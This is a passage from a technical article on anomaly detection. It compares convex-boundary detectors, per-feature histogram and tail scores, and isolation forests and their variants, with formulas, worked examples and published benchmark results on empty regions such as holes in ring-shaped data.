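where X is the table of training compounds. Leverage is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, and the study sets the limit at 3(p + 1)/n for p features and n compounds. The compounds that pass both tests lie where a box and an ellipsoid overlap, and the overlap of two convex sets is convex.

### Hulls, depth and peeling

A hull-based rule accepts any input inside the convex hull of the training data, on the reasoning that a model should be more reliable between its training points than beyond them. But *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) warned that neither a box nor a hull can identify empty regions inside the data. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) gives this limitation as a reason to estimate density instead, using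 points on a circle as its example.

A hull test gives only a yes or a no, while a depth function gives a score. Written as a share of the n training points, Tukey depth is

depth(x) = minᵤ (1/n) × (number of i with u·xᵢ ≤ u·x)

where u runs over all directions. In two dimensions, this means drawing every possible line through x and finding the one with the fewest training points on one side. Low depth means unusual, so the anomaly score is the negative of the depth. The points above any given depth form a convex region, and the centre of the ring, with a depth close to 50%, is the deepest point.

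The bagplot, a two-dimensional version of the box plot, uses the same idea. *Statistical depth meets computational geometry* (2015) describes it as taking a central region called the "bag", enlarging it threefold around the deepest point, and treating any point outside the enlarged region as an outlier. Because the bag is convex, the enlarged region is also convex.

Tukey depth has two other drawbacks. It is zero everywhere outside the hull, so it can't tell a near miss from an extreme value. It is also slow to compute exactly, because the time grows roughly as n to the power d − 1. Mozharovskyi and Valla prefer projection depth, which looks for the direction in which x is most extreme:

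depth(x) = 1 / (1 + maxᵤ |u·x − median| / MAD)

The median and the MAD (median absolute deviation, a measure of spread) are computed from the training data projected onto direction u. In their tests, this depth measure found a tight group of ten anomalies among 90 normal points, which Tukey depth could not separate. But in the ring, the median in every direction is close to zero, so the centre again gets almost the highest possible depth.

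Some depth functions, such as simplicial depth, can have non-convex regions. In two dimensions, the simplicial depth of x is the share of triangles containing x, among all triangles whose corners are training points. In the ring, about a quarter of these triangles contain the centre, more than contain any other point, so the centre is the deepest point. Mozharovskyi and Valla say that a depth function should never increase as one moves straight out from its deepest point. A detector that flags points with low depth under such a function can't flag the deepest point without flagging every other point, even if the deepest point is in a hole.

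Hull peeling removes the points on the outermost hull, then those on the next, and scores each point by its layer, so all points on the same hull get the same score. In *LOSDD*, Boiar, Liebig and Schubert (2022) applied this method to two clusters with some scattered noise. The first five hulls each wrapped around both clusters, so the method missed the anomalies between them.

### A detector based on hull volume

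Itai, Bar Ilan and Lazebnik (2025), in *Tighten The Lasso*, used the convex hull to clean contaminated data, relying on the fact that a few distant points can greatly enlarge it. In their illustration, adding two anomalies to a small dataset increased the hull's area from 2.54 to 3.79.

The algorithm computes the convex hull of the whole dataset and its volume. For each corner of the hull, it then computes how much the volume would shrink without that point. It removes the corner that causes the largest reduction and labels it an anomaly. It repeats this on the remaining points until a stopping rule applies. One rule stops when a removal shrinks the hull by less than 1% of the first reduction in volume. Another looks for the "elbow" where further removals make little difference. A third, which is unrealistic, stops after removing as many points as there are true anomalies.

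The running time can grow as the fourth power of the number of points. To keep it manageable, Itai and colleagues first reduced each dataset to two dimensions, using either linear principal component analysis (PCA) or nonlinear t-SNE. Standard t-SNE arranges a fixed set of points and has no rule for adding new ones, so the t-SNE version could not score live inputs without further work.

Itai and colleagues compared the method with seven others on ten datasets. They reported AUROC and the F1 score, which combines recall and precision (the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies).

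| Method | F1, all ten datasets | AUROC, all ten | F1, four "hull-friendly" | AUROC, four "hull-friendly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull volume (t-SNE, elbow rule) | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Isolation forest | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.78 |

The "hull-friendly" datasets are those whose hulls shrank a lot in the first ten steps. The paper describes the method as comparable to the best existing techniques, but neither measure compares the methods fairly. The isolation forest was set to flag 10% of inputs, while in three of the four hull-friendly datasets fewer than 3% were anomalies, so most of its flags had to be wrong. AUROC favors the isolation forest because it has a graded score, while the hull method's AUROC is about what its yes-or-no flags alone would give.

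On a ring with anomalies in the middle, the hull method found none of the anomalies (an F1 of 0), even when given the number to remove. It can remove only corners of the hull, and a central point can't become a corner until much of the ring is gone. The isolation forest had an F1 of 1.0, but Itai and colleagues fitted it to data that included the anomalies, whereas a monitor may be trained only on clean data. They call such shapes relatively rare in real data but did not measure how common they are.

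### Scoring one feature at a time

Some detectors score each feature separately and add up the results. They are fast and easy to interpret. Their acceptance regions need not be convex, so the proof above doesn't cover them.

The histogram-based outlier score (HBOS) comes from Goldstein and Dengel (2012), in *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)*. It builds a histogram of each feature, scales it so that the tallest bar has a height of 1, and looks up the height hⱼ of the bar that contains xⱼ:

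HBOS(x) = Σⱼ log(1 / hⱼ(xⱼ))

On a dataset of a million records with 15 features, HBOS took 38 seconds, while the local outlier factor took almost 24 hours.

HBOS can detect a gap in a single feature. If the pump has only run near 1,000 or 3,000 revolutions per minute, the histogram bin at 2,000 is empty, so a reading there gets a very high score. A range check, an ellipsoid and a hull would all accept that reading.

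The ring's hole is harder for HBOS to detect because it appears only when the two coordinates are combined. Each histogram has just a shallow dip, where the bar at zero is about 67% as high as the tallest. The centre therefore scores 2 × log(1/0.67), or about 0.79. Roughly 82% of normal points score lower than that, so HBOS does much better here than the Mahalanobis distance. But the centre has the highest score in the hole, and a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate is above that score, so HBOS would miss the entire hole at that threshold.

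*Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)* (Islam, 2025) adds a two-dimensional histogram for every pair of features, so the ring's hole would appear as a patch of empty cells. Across 17 datasets, this improved the AUROC on ten, lowered it on six and left one unchanged. The largest gain was from 0.70 to 0.85. The largest loss, from 0.83 to 0.63, doesn't fit Islam's description of the losses as slight. The method can still miss anomalies inside a hollow ball, because the hole is only a dip in each two-dimensional histogram. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of features, reaching 37,401 for the dataset with 274 features.

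ECOD, by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ECOD*, looks only at the tails. For each feature, let Lⱼ be the share of training values at or below xⱼ, and Rⱼ the share at or above it. ECOD computes two sums:

left = −Σⱼ log Lⱼ  and  right = −Σⱼ log Rⱼ

It also computes a third sum that uses the left tail for left-skewed features and the right tail for the others. The score is the largest of the three sums.

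At the centre of the ring, about half of the training values lie on each side in both features, so all three sums are 2 log 2, or about 1.39. No point can score lower, because Lⱼ and Rⱼ add up to about 1, so their product is at most about 1/4 and the larger of the first two sums is at least log 2 per feature. ECOD therefore rates the centre as the most normal place, as the Mahalanobis distance does. If the pump spends half its time at each speed, ECOD also gives 2,000 revolutions per minute the lowest possible score and misses a gap that HBOS would detect.

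ECOD still had the highest average AUROC of 12 detectors on 30 standard datasets, 0.825 compared with 0.809 for the isolation forest. It did badly when anomalies were in the middle of every feature, as in a speech dataset where its AUROC was 0.485. Li and colleagues argue that anomalies rarely look normal in every feature, and say they did not design ECOD for data with several peaks and anomalies between them. ECOD's high average suggests that many anomalies in these datasets were in the tails, and is weak evidence of how it would do on a dataset with holes.

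### When a convex boundary is enough, and how to repair it

A convex detector works well when the normal data form one compact cluster and the anomalies of concern lie outside it. For example, an ellipsoid suits a machine that has a single operating point and whose faults push its readings away from that point. In *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend distance-based methods that ignore the shape of the distribution if the anomalies are known to be in its extreme tails. When the data have many features, new inputs rarely fall inside the hull, as a later section discusses.

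People can also inspect a simple boundary, which is another reason to choose one. An engineer can read all 28 limits of the helicopter check, compare them with the flight envelope and see which one an input broke. Similarly, ECOD attributed the high score of one malignant sample in a breast cancer dataset to three of nine features, including the uniformity of cell size. Being able to inspect a range check may justify keeping it even when a second detector has to catch the anomalies it misses.

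If the data form separate clusters, a developer can fit an ellipsoid to each one and use the distance to the nearest:

score(x) = minₖ Dₖ(x)

Fitting one ellipsoid per cluster makes the accepted region a union of ellipsoids, which need not be convex. Suppose a pump spends half its time at a speed of 1,000 and half at 3,000, with a standard deviation of 50 around each. A single ellipsoid fitted to all the data has its mean at 2,000, so it gives a reading of 2,000 a distance of 0. With one ellipsoid per cluster, the same reading is 20 standard deviations from the nearest mean.

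This is harder for a ring, which has no separate clusters. If we cut it into two halves and fit an ellipse to each, about 17% of normal points still score higher than the centre. With eight equal slices, every normal point is within 2.6 of its nearest ellipse's mean, while the centre is 4.2 away. A threshold of 2.6 then flags the part of the hole within a radius of about 1.1 and accepts the rest. The developer has to choose the number of pieces and can't tell from clean data alone how many a given hole requires.

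The alternative is to change the coordinates, as when switching to distance and angle turns the ring into a rectangle. The change has to be non-linear, because rescaling, rotating or shearing the data turns a convex region into another convex region with the anomaly still inside. Sahigara and colleagues make this point about PCA, which lets a box follow correlated features but does not detect the empty regions.

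Kernel methods change the coordinates implicitly. Support vector data description finds the smallest ball around the training data, while allowing some points to fall outside. In the original coordinates, the ball is convex, so it also encloses any gaps between the points inside it and misses anomalies there. With a Gaussian kernel, which measures similarity by how close two points are, a ball in the new coordinates can correspond to a curved boundary or several separate regions in the original ones. In one example from Boiar and colleagues, the boundary around two clusters also enclosed much of the empty space between them, and it split in two only after their method removed 15 outliers from the training data.

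## How an isolation forest scores a new input

An isolation forest cuts the training data at random and counts how many cuts it takes to separate an input from the rest. Unusual inputs tend to need fewer cuts. The region it accepts need not be convex, so in principle it can reject inputs that fall in a gap between two clusters. Whether it does depends on how many training points lie on each side of the gap and whether any lie inside it.

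### The algorithm

Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the method in *Isolation Forest* (2008). To build one tree, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Draw a random subsample of ψ training points.
2. Pick one feature at random, then pick a cut value at random between the lowest and highest values of that feature in the group.
3. Put the points at or below the cut in one group and the rest in another.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each group until it contains a single point, contains only identical points, or reaches a limit on the number of cuts.

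By default, *IsolationForest* in the machine-learning toolkit Weka builds 100 trees, each from a subsample of 256 points. The Python library scikit-learn limits each tree's depth to log₂ of the subsample size, rounded up, which is 8 cuts for 256 points.

To score an input x, the forest sends it down each tree and counts the cuts it passes on the way to a final group, or leaf. This count is the path length h(x). If the tree stopped at its limit and left m points in the leaf, the algorithm adds an estimate of the further cuts needed to separate them:

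c(m) = 2H₍ₘ₋₁₎ − 2(m − 1)/m

Here H₍ₘ₋₁₎ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1). For example, an input that reaches a leaf of ten points after eight cuts gets a path length of 8 + 3.86 = 11.86. The formula comes from binary search trees, which branch in the same way, and gives the average path length of an unsuccessful search.

The forest averages the path lengths over all trees and converts the average, E[h(x)], into a score:

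s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(ψ))

For a subsample of 256, c(ψ) is 10.25. An input with that average path length scores 0.5, one with an average of 5 scores 0.71, and one with an average of 12 scores 0.44. Shallower inputs always have higher anomaly scores, so the examples below compare depths directly.

### Why it is a common first choice

The 2008 paper reports that running time grows linearly with the amount of data and that the method needs little memory. Both follow from the small subsamples. A complete isolation tree on 256 distinct points has 511 nodes, by the count in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (Cao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), so a hundred trees need about 51,000 nodes whether the training set has ten thousand points or ten million. Scoring an input takes at most 800 comparisons, each between one feature and one number.

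The forest also doesn't use distances between points, so developers don't have to put the features on a common scale. Measuring a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius changes the cut values but not the probability of each split. *RIFT*, which uses distances, had to rescale every feature first.

Subsampling can also expose a tight group of anomalies that would look like a small normal cluster in the full data. If 30 of 10,000 training points belong to such a group, a subsample of 256 contains fewer than one of them on average.

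Cao and colleagues also list robustness to irrelevant features as an advantage, but this robustness is limited. If only one feature in 100 reveals an anomaly, about eight of the 800 cuts will use it. The randomness also makes the forest's performance less consistent. In tests on standard datasets, *RIFT* found that its AUROC varied by about 2% between random seeds.

### Expected depth on a line

Zheng and colleagues derived the exact average depth for data with one feature. To simplify, they assumed that every tree uses all the training points and has no depth limit. They argue that a depth limit does not change the order of the depths.

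The growth of a tree can be treated as a random walk. To follow one training point, we only need to record the lowest and highest points still in its group. Each cut raises the lower end or lowers the upper end, and the walk stops when only the point itself remains. A cut is equally likely to fall anywhere in the group's range, so the chance that it falls in a particular gap between neighboring points is the gap's length divided by the length of the range.

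Suppose the training data are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and we follow the point 1. The first cut falls between 2 and 10 with probability 8/12, which leaves 1 in a group with 0 and 2. The next cut removes either 0 or 2, and a third isolates 1, so its depth is 3. Other sequences of cuts can give other depths.

For sorted training points x₁ to xₙ, the average over all possible trees is

h̄(xᵢ) = Σⱼ₌₂…ᵢ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁) + Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁…ₙ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ)

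The first sum covers the gaps to the left of xᵢ and the second covers those to the right. Each term is a gap's length divided by the distance from xᵢ to the gap's far end. *RIFT* describes this ratio as the gap's apparent size viewed from xᵢ.

The ratio is also a probability. A cut in a distant gap adds to the depth of xᵢ only if no earlier cut has separated xᵢ from that gap. The first cut between xᵢ and the gap's far end falls in the gap with a probability equal to the gap's share of that distance. Adding up these probabilities for all the gaps gives the expected number of cuts. For the point 0, the sum is 1/1 + 1/2 + 8/10 + 1/11 + 1/12, or 2.474.

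A real forest has a finite number of trees, so its average differs from this value. Zheng and colleagues prove that the difference shrinks as trees are added, but their bound is very loose. With 256 points, the bound requires almost half a million trees to guarantee an error below half a cut with 95% confidence. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the error fell rapidly between 100 and 1,000 trees.

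### A gap between six training points

A monitor has to score inputs that were not in its training data. Zheng and colleagues show that an unseen point between two neighbouring training points gets a depth on the straight line between theirs:

h̄(x) = h̄(xᵢ) + [(x − xᵢ)/(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)] × [h̄(xᵢ₊₁) − h̄(xᵢ)]

A new point outside the range of the data gets the depth of the nearest end point. The table applies these rules to the six training points, and then to the same data with 6 added.

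| Input | Expected depth, trained without 6 | Expected depth, trained with 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 12 | 2.474 | 2.741 |
| 1 or 11 | 3.080 | 3.435 |
| 2 or 10 | 2.711 | 3.211 |
| 6 | 2.711 | 2.733 |
| 1,000 | 2.474 | 2.741 |

When the training data is clean, the unseen 6 gets the same anomaly score as 2 and 10, and a lower score than 0 and 12. Any threshold that flags 6 therefore also flags those four points, which are two thirds of the training data. The input 1,000 gets the highest score the forest can give, but the training point 12 gets the same score, so the forest scores a value just beyond the data the same as one far beyond it.

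The scores don't reveal the gap between 2 and 10 because each tree cuts it only once. After that cut, no group spans the gap, so no later cut can fall there. If the cut falls at 7, the unseen 6 joins the group 0, 1, 2. All later cuts in that group fall between 0 and 2, so the 6 follows the same path as 2. If the cut falls at 5 instead, the 6 follows the same path as 10. In every tree, the 6 gets the same depth as either 2 or 10.

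Widening the gap doesn't make a point inside it easier to isolate than the end points. If the second cluster moves to 100, 101 and 102, an unseen point at 51 has an expected depth of 2.52, while the end points have 2.50. The interpolation rule means a point in a gap can never be shallower than both of its neighbours, however far away they are.

When 6 is in the training data, a tree needs a cut on each side to isolate it. The first cut falls in one of those two gaps with probability 2/3. That leaves 6 at the end of a group such as 6, 10, 11, 12, and the next cut isolates it with probability 2/3. 6 becomes the shallowest point, with an average depth of 2.733 compared with 2.741 for the end points. Its own depth hardly changes, but every other point becomes deeper because the trees need more cuts.

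The margin of 0.008 is too small to matter in practice. In a forest of 100 trees, the random error in the difference between two depths is about 0.1, so either point could come out shallower. Subsampling also weakens the effect of including the anomaly in the training data. With 10,000 training points and subsamples of 256, a given point is absent from 97% of the trees, and those trees score it as they would a new point.

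### Larger samples make the gap visible

Three points per cluster is an extreme case. Jain, Seth and Tomar (2026), in *Corrected mean depths and pairwise score fluctuations in isolation trees*, derived the average depth for large samples from two separate intervals. Suppose the training data are spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 2 and from 10 to 12, with half in each, and every tree uses 256 points. Their formulas give these expected depths:

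| Input | Expected depth |
|---|---|
| Middle of either cluster (1 or 11) | 10.1 |
| Anywhere in the gap (2 to 10) | 6.7 |
| Outer edge of the data or beyond | 6.4 |

The gap is still slightly deeper than the outer edge, as in the six-point example, but now much shallower than most normal points. A threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs would be at a depth of about 7.7 and would flag the whole gap.

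A point inside a cluster has many close neighbours on both sides. Separating it from the neighbours on each side takes about ln m cuts, where m is the number of points in the tree, so its depth grows like 2 ln m. A point in the gap between clusters ends up at the edge of one cluster, with close neighbours on only one side, so its depth grows like ln m.

Jain and colleagues checked their formulas on a similar pair of intervals, using 32,768 simulated samples of 2,048 points. At seven locations, including one in the gap, the average number of cuts was within 0.0044 of the prediction. However, their trees had no depth limit, and they say it is an open question whether the corrections also hold for standard trees, which have one.

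The training set should also be much larger than the subsample. When every tree used the same 256 training points, the difference in depth between two inputs varied from one training set to another, with a standard deviation of 1.04 cuts. More trees can't reduce that variation, because they all use the same data. Jain and colleagues proved that the variance falls in proportion to m/N, where N is the size of the full training set.

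In large samples, adding an interior point to the training data raises that point's expected depth by half a cut. This is another reason to set the threshold on held-out inputs, although the effect is small if each point appears in few trees.

### Path length as an indirect density estimate

*Signatures to help interpretability of anomalies* (2025), a paper on explaining isolation forest scores, describes shallow branches as "underdense regions of the parameter space".

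 That is partly right. For data with density f on a single interval from a to b, Jain and colleagues give the average depth of an unseen point inside the interval as approximately

2 ln m + 2γ − 1/2 + 2 ln f(x) + ln[(x − a)(b − x)]

where γ is about 0.577. They corrected the constants in an earlier version of the formula by Zheng and colleagues, but kept its terms for density and position.

Because of the density term, doubling the density at a point adds 1.4 cuts to its depth. The position term is largest in the middle of the interval, so central points look more normal even when the density is the same everywhere. A point 5% of the way in from the edge is 1.7 cuts shallower than one in the middle. The middle point would be equally shallow if the density there were divided by 2.3.

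The two terms can also cancel. If a whole dataset is stretched to ten times its width, the density falls by a factor of ten but no depth changes. The effect is similar for separate clusters. With training data of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 10, 11 and 12, the points in the first cluster are ten times closer together than those in the second. The middle points of the two clusters have similar depths, 3.17 and 2.93, although a density estimate would differ between them by a factor of about ten.

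In a gap in the data, the density is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, but the depth the forest assigns to an input there stays between the depths of the two neighbouring points. The forest therefore differs most from a density estimate in empty regions, where a density estimate is most useful for monitoring.

Standard trees do count points in one place, the leaves at the depth limit. With subsamples of 256, this limit is 8, below the average path length of 10.25, so many normal inputs reach it. Their path lengths then include the correction c(m), which grows with the number of training points m in the leaf. "Density-agnostic" therefore poorly describes how a forest ranks points within a cluster, though it better describes how the forest treats clusters of different widths and the space between them.

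### How far away an anomaly must be

Zheng and colleagues also compared how far an anomaly must be from the normal points for an isolation forest and for a kNN detector to detect it. A kNN detector scores a point by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours. In this comparison, the anomalies are already in the training data, and the forest counts as detecting an anomaly if that anomaly is shallower than every normal point.

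U and L are the largest and smallest gaps between neighbouring normal points, κ is their ratio U/L, and δ is their difference U − L. There are n₀ normal points and, in the clustered case, n₁ anomalies. Except in the entry U × κ, the table omits constant factors and shows only how the required distance grows.

| Anomaly | Isolation forest | kNN |
|---|---|---|
| Single point beyond the edge | U × κ | kδ |
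| Single point in the middle | √(n₀κ) | kδ |
| Cluster of n₁ points beyond the edge | n₁²κ | kδ |

Stretching the data does not change any depth in the forest, so the forest's entries for the middle and the cluster make sense only as multiples of the spacing between normal points.

An isolation forest needs a much wider gap to single out an anomaly in the middle of the data than one beyond the edge. Suppose 1,000 normal points are spaced one unit apart. By the exact depth formula, an anomaly beyond the edge becomes the shallowest point once it is more than one unit away. An anomaly between two groups of 500 needs about 33 units of empty space on each side. With a kNN detector with k = 5, just over two units on each side is enough.

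The theorems assume that κ is at least √(n + 3), where n is the total number of points. Evenly spaced data break this assumption, but Zheng and colleagues found that it held for all but 13 of the 930,751 features without repeated values in OpenML, a collection of public datasets. The theorem for an anomaly in the middle also assumes equal numbers of normal points on each side of it, and the theorem for clusters assumes that the anomalies are a small minority.

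The thresholds hold even for the worst arrangement of the normal points, so they can be far too pessimistic. For 100 random points spread over an interval of length 1, the smallest gap is typically about 0.0001 and the largest about 0.05. The ratio κ is then about 500, so U × κ is about 25 times the width of the whole dataset. Yet an anomaly only 0.05 beyond the edge has an expected depth of about 4.0, versus about 5.2 on average for the point at the opposite edge, so the forest would usually detect it. The table is more useful for seeing what makes detection harder than for estimating how far away an anomaly must be in a particular dataset.

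The forest's thresholds depend only on the data, whereas kNN requires the developer to choose k, and the right choice depends on the anomalies. If k is smaller than a cluster of anomalies, each anomaly has enough close neighbours to look normal. If k is too large, the detector can miss a single anomaly near the edge. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with 20 random points, kNN could miss a cluster at the edge when k was too small, while the forest found it without tuning. This advantage matters when a monitor's training data is clean, because its developers have no anomalies to tune k on.

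The number of points used to build each tree can affect which anomalies the forest finds. Zheng and colleagues describe the forest's parameters as mainly a trade-off between accuracy and computation, but their theory leaves out subsampling. *RIFT* tested a related detector that also averages over trees built from subsamples. Reducing the subsample from 256 points to 4 raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.914 on a mammography dataset with tight groups of anomalies, but lowered it from 0.677 to 0.611 on a satellite dataset.

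### Why the theory stops at one dimension

With one feature, the order of the points and the gaps between them determine every expected depth. With two or more features, a cut on one changes which points remain, and so where the next cut on another can fall. Zheng and colleagues found that even five points in two dimensions can require at least six formulas for expected depth, depending on their arrangement. The number of states in the random walk grows exponentially with the number of features.

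Two obvious shortcuts can give the wrong expected depth, as the points (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5) show. The first calculates the expected depth for each feature separately and takes the average. For the first point, this gives 492/288, but the true value is 491/288. The second adds up the contributions from the points on either side, which works when there is only one feature. For the third point, this gives 744/288 instead of 745/288.

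These errors are tiny, but the four points lie almost on a straight line, so we can infer little from this example about how large the errors could be for other shapes. Zheng and colleagues suggest looking for upper and lower bounds on the depth instead of an exact formula. For now, their results apply directly to a gap in a single feature, such as a pump's speed, but not to a hole that appears only when two features are combined.

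## Empty regions that isolation forests accept

When data have two or more features, an isolation forest can miss anomalies in holes surrounded by training data and in empty areas that line up with dense clusters along the axes. Areas of the second kind can lie well outside the convex hull of the training data. Researchers have proposed many modified forests, but a change that fixes one defect may not fix the other.

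### The ring experiment

Marteau and colleagues tested an isolation forest on the ring from the first section, which lies between circles of radius 1.5 and 4 centered on (0, 0). They built 512 trees from 1,000 normal points, with a subsample of 64 for each tree. They scored 1,000 new normal points and two groups of anomalies. One group was centered on (3, 3), just beyond the ring's outer edge, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, and the other was centered on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.71.

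The isolation forest's AUROC was 0.925 for the anomalies at the edge and 0.441, slightly worse than chance, for the anomalies at the centre. Marteau and colleagues call empty regions like the centre "blind spots".

Overlap with the normal data can't explain the forest's poor result at the centre. About 10% of the central anomalies fall inside the ring, compared with about 30% of those at the edge, which the forest detected well. The overlap does prevent any detector from reaching an AUROC of 1.

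### Why the centre needs so many cuts

Each cut uses one feature, so a tree has to separate the centre from the data on its left and right and from the data above and below. Suppose the cuts fall at −2 and 2 on each axis, halfway between the centre and the outer edge. The first cut leaves the centre in a group of about 49 of the 64 points, and the next three reduce the group to 37, 24 and 13. Those 13 points lie in the corners of the remaining square, outside the hole. The formula for c(m) in the previous section gives an average of 4.4 more cuts to separate 13 points, for a total of 8.4. The average for all 64 points is 7.5, so the centre looks slightly more normal than a typical point.

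Two of the same cuts are enough to separate an anomaly at (3, 3) from nearly all the other points. The cut at x = 2 leaves it with about 15 points, and the cut at y = 2 then leaves it with about two.

Some random cuts fall closer to the hole and leave fewer training points grouped with its centre. But the centre, like any unseen point, always shares a leaf, and therefore a path length, with at least one training point. The same is true of the gap on a line that Zheng and colleagues analysed.

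The result also depends on the size of the hole. If all the training points lay on a thin circle of radius 4, the square between −2 and 2 would be empty, and isolating the centre would take fewer cuts. This may help explain why Itai and colleagues' forest detected every anomaly in the middle of a ring, although those anomalies were also in its training data. But *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2019) gives an example where an isolation forest performs poorly with two anomalies at the centre of a circle, which were also in the data.

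### Empty corners that look normal

Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, found the second defect by mapping a forest's scores across the plane. They trained the forest on two round clusters, centered near (0, 10) and (10, 0). The map showed both clusters as normal, but also showed two "ghost" clusters near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there were no data.

The corner (0, 0) has the same horizontal coordinate as the first cluster and the same vertical coordinate as the second. If a tree's first cut is vertical and separates the clusters, the corner joins the cluster around (0, 10). It lies below every point in that cluster, so horizontal cuts quickly reduce the number of points grouped with it. But it is in the middle of the cluster horizontally, so vertical cuts remove points more slowly. The corner ends up with the path length of a training point at the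 bottom of the cluster. If the first cut is horizontal, the corner joins the other cluster and the same thing happens with the axes swapped.

Now compare the corner with (5, 5), the midpoint between the clusters. After the first cut, the midpoint lies beyond its cluster in both directions, so every cut quickly reduces its group. For evenly filled square clusters of m points, a rough calculation gives these path lengths, leaving out constants:

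| Input | Approximate path length |
|---|---|
| Midpoint between the clusters (5, 5) | ln m |
| Empty corner (0, 0) | 4/3 × ln m |
| Inside a cluster | 2 ln m |

The corner takes about a third more cuts to isolate than the midpoint, so the forest scores it as more normal, even though the midpoint is inside the convex hull and the corner is far outside it. A single ellipse fitted to the same data makes the opposite mistake and treats the midpoint as more normal. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 1, the ellipse puts the corner about seven standard deviations from the mean and the midpoint at the mean. A forest and a convex detector therefore wrongly accept different regions, and an anomaly outside the hull may still be hard for a forest to detect.

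A milder version of the problem appears with a single round cluster. Hariri and colleagues compare the points (4, 0) and (3, 3), which are about equally far from a cluster at (0, 0). The first is level with the cluster's centre and takes more cuts to isolate, so it looks more normal. *RIFT* also found streaks parallel to the axes in its maps of isolation forest scores.

### Sloping cuts fix the corners, not the hole

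Hariri and colleagues' Extended Isolation Forest cuts the data with lines of random slope. At each step, it draws a random direction n and a random point p within the range of the group's values. An input x goes to the left if

(x − p) · n ≤ 0

and to the right otherwise. With more than two features, the cut is a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions.

A sloping line can pass between (0, 0) and both clusters, leaving the corner on a side with no training points. An input there is isolated in one step, which can't happen in a standard tree. Because the slopes are random, no direction is special, so lining up with a cluster along an axis no longer matters. Hariri and colleagues also tried rotating the data by a random angle for each tree. This removed the ghost clusters too, but each tree still had its own bias, and only the average across trees improved.

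They trained both kinds of forest on 2,000 points and then added 200 anomalies. Sloping cuts raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.999 with one cluster and from 0.869 to 0.999 with two. A third dataset followed a wavy line, and a standard forest accepted the empty space between the waves as normal. Sloping cuts raised the AUROC on this dataset from 0.809 to 0.924. But the paper gives the same four results for this dataset as for a real one on forest cover, so at least one set of results is probably a mistake.

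Straight cuts of any slope have trouble isolating a point in an enclosed hole. Any line through the centre of the ring divides the data in half, so the first cut always leaves the centre with at least half of the points. Later sloping cuts don't help much more than axis-parallel ones. Three of them at a distance of 2 from the centre can form a triangle around it that still contains about 20 of the 64 training points, and six can form a hexagon that contains about ten.

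In *Random Partitioning Forest for Point-Wise and Collective Anomaly Detection*, Marteau (2020) tested this on the ring with three extra features of random noise. The standard forest had an AUROC of 0.679 and the extended forest 0.607. Marteau concluded that the blind spot remains with sloping cuts. Each AUROC covers all the anomalies in the test, so the results do not show whether the extended forest did worse in the hole or elsewhere, but they give no sign that it solved the problem.

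Results on real data are mixed. Hariri and colleagues tested sloping cuts on four real datasets besides forest cover, and the AUROC rose on all four, by between 0.003 and 0.064. In Marteau's comparison of seven methods on 40 datasets, the extended forest had a slightly worse average rank than the standard one (4.7 against 4.2, where 1 is best), but the difference was not statistically significant.

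More recent work also changes the cuts. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) makes some slopes more likely than others, so the forest responds more strongly to unusual values in chosen features. *Robust Isolation Forest using Soft Sparse Random Projection and Valley Emphasis Method* (2025) combines random projections with cuts that tend to fall in the sparse "valleys" between dense areas.

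### Measuring the distance inside a leaf

Although the centre of the ring shares its leaf with training points, it is at least 1.5 away from each of them. Marteau and colleagues use this distance in their Hybrid Isolation Forest. During training, the forest stores the centroid, or average position, of the training points in each leaf. It then measures how far a new input is from the centroid of its leaf and averages that distance over all trees. After rescaling both scores using the training data, it combines them:

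score = α × (path-length score) + (1 − α) × (distance score)

With α = 1, this ranks inputs exactly as a standard forest does. With α = 0, it uses only the distance.

The distance should also expose the false corners, which are far from the training points in their leaves. It works best when leaves are small, because a leaf containing points from opposite sides of the ring could have its centroid in the hole, which would make the centre look normal. Using distances also loses one of the forest's advantages, because the result now depends on each feature's units. Marteau and colleagues rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 in their network tests.

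The main comparison on the ring included a third group of anomalies at the opposite edge, around (−3, −3). Over ten repeats, the hybrid method raised the average AUROC for all three groups together from 0.793 to 0.937. The best value of α was about 0.25, which gave the distance three times the weight of the path length. A lower α improved detection at the centre but made it worse at the edges.

Marteau and colleagues chose α to maximise the AUROC they reported, which requires labelled anomalies. They tuned the two settings of a one-class support vector machine (SVM), a method that learns a curved boundary around normal data, in the same way. The tuned SVM scored 0.940, and its difference from the hybrid method was not statistically significant. Developers of a monitor usually have no labelled anomalies, so they should expect both methods to score lower in practice. Marteau and colleagues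 suggest a default α of between 0.2 and 0.5, but they based that range on the same ring.

The standard forest's own result also varies from test to test:

| Test on the ring | Anomalies | Trees | Points per tree | Standard forest's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marteau and colleagues, first test | One edge group | 512 | 64 | 0.925 |
| Marteau and colleagues, first test | Centre | 512 | 64 | 0.441 |
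| Marteau and colleagues, ten repeats | Centre and two edge groups | 512 | 64 | 0.793 |
| Marteau and colleagues, comparison with SVMs | Centre and edge | 2,048 | 64 | 0.730 |
| Marteau | Centre and one edge group | 128 | 512 | 0.73 |

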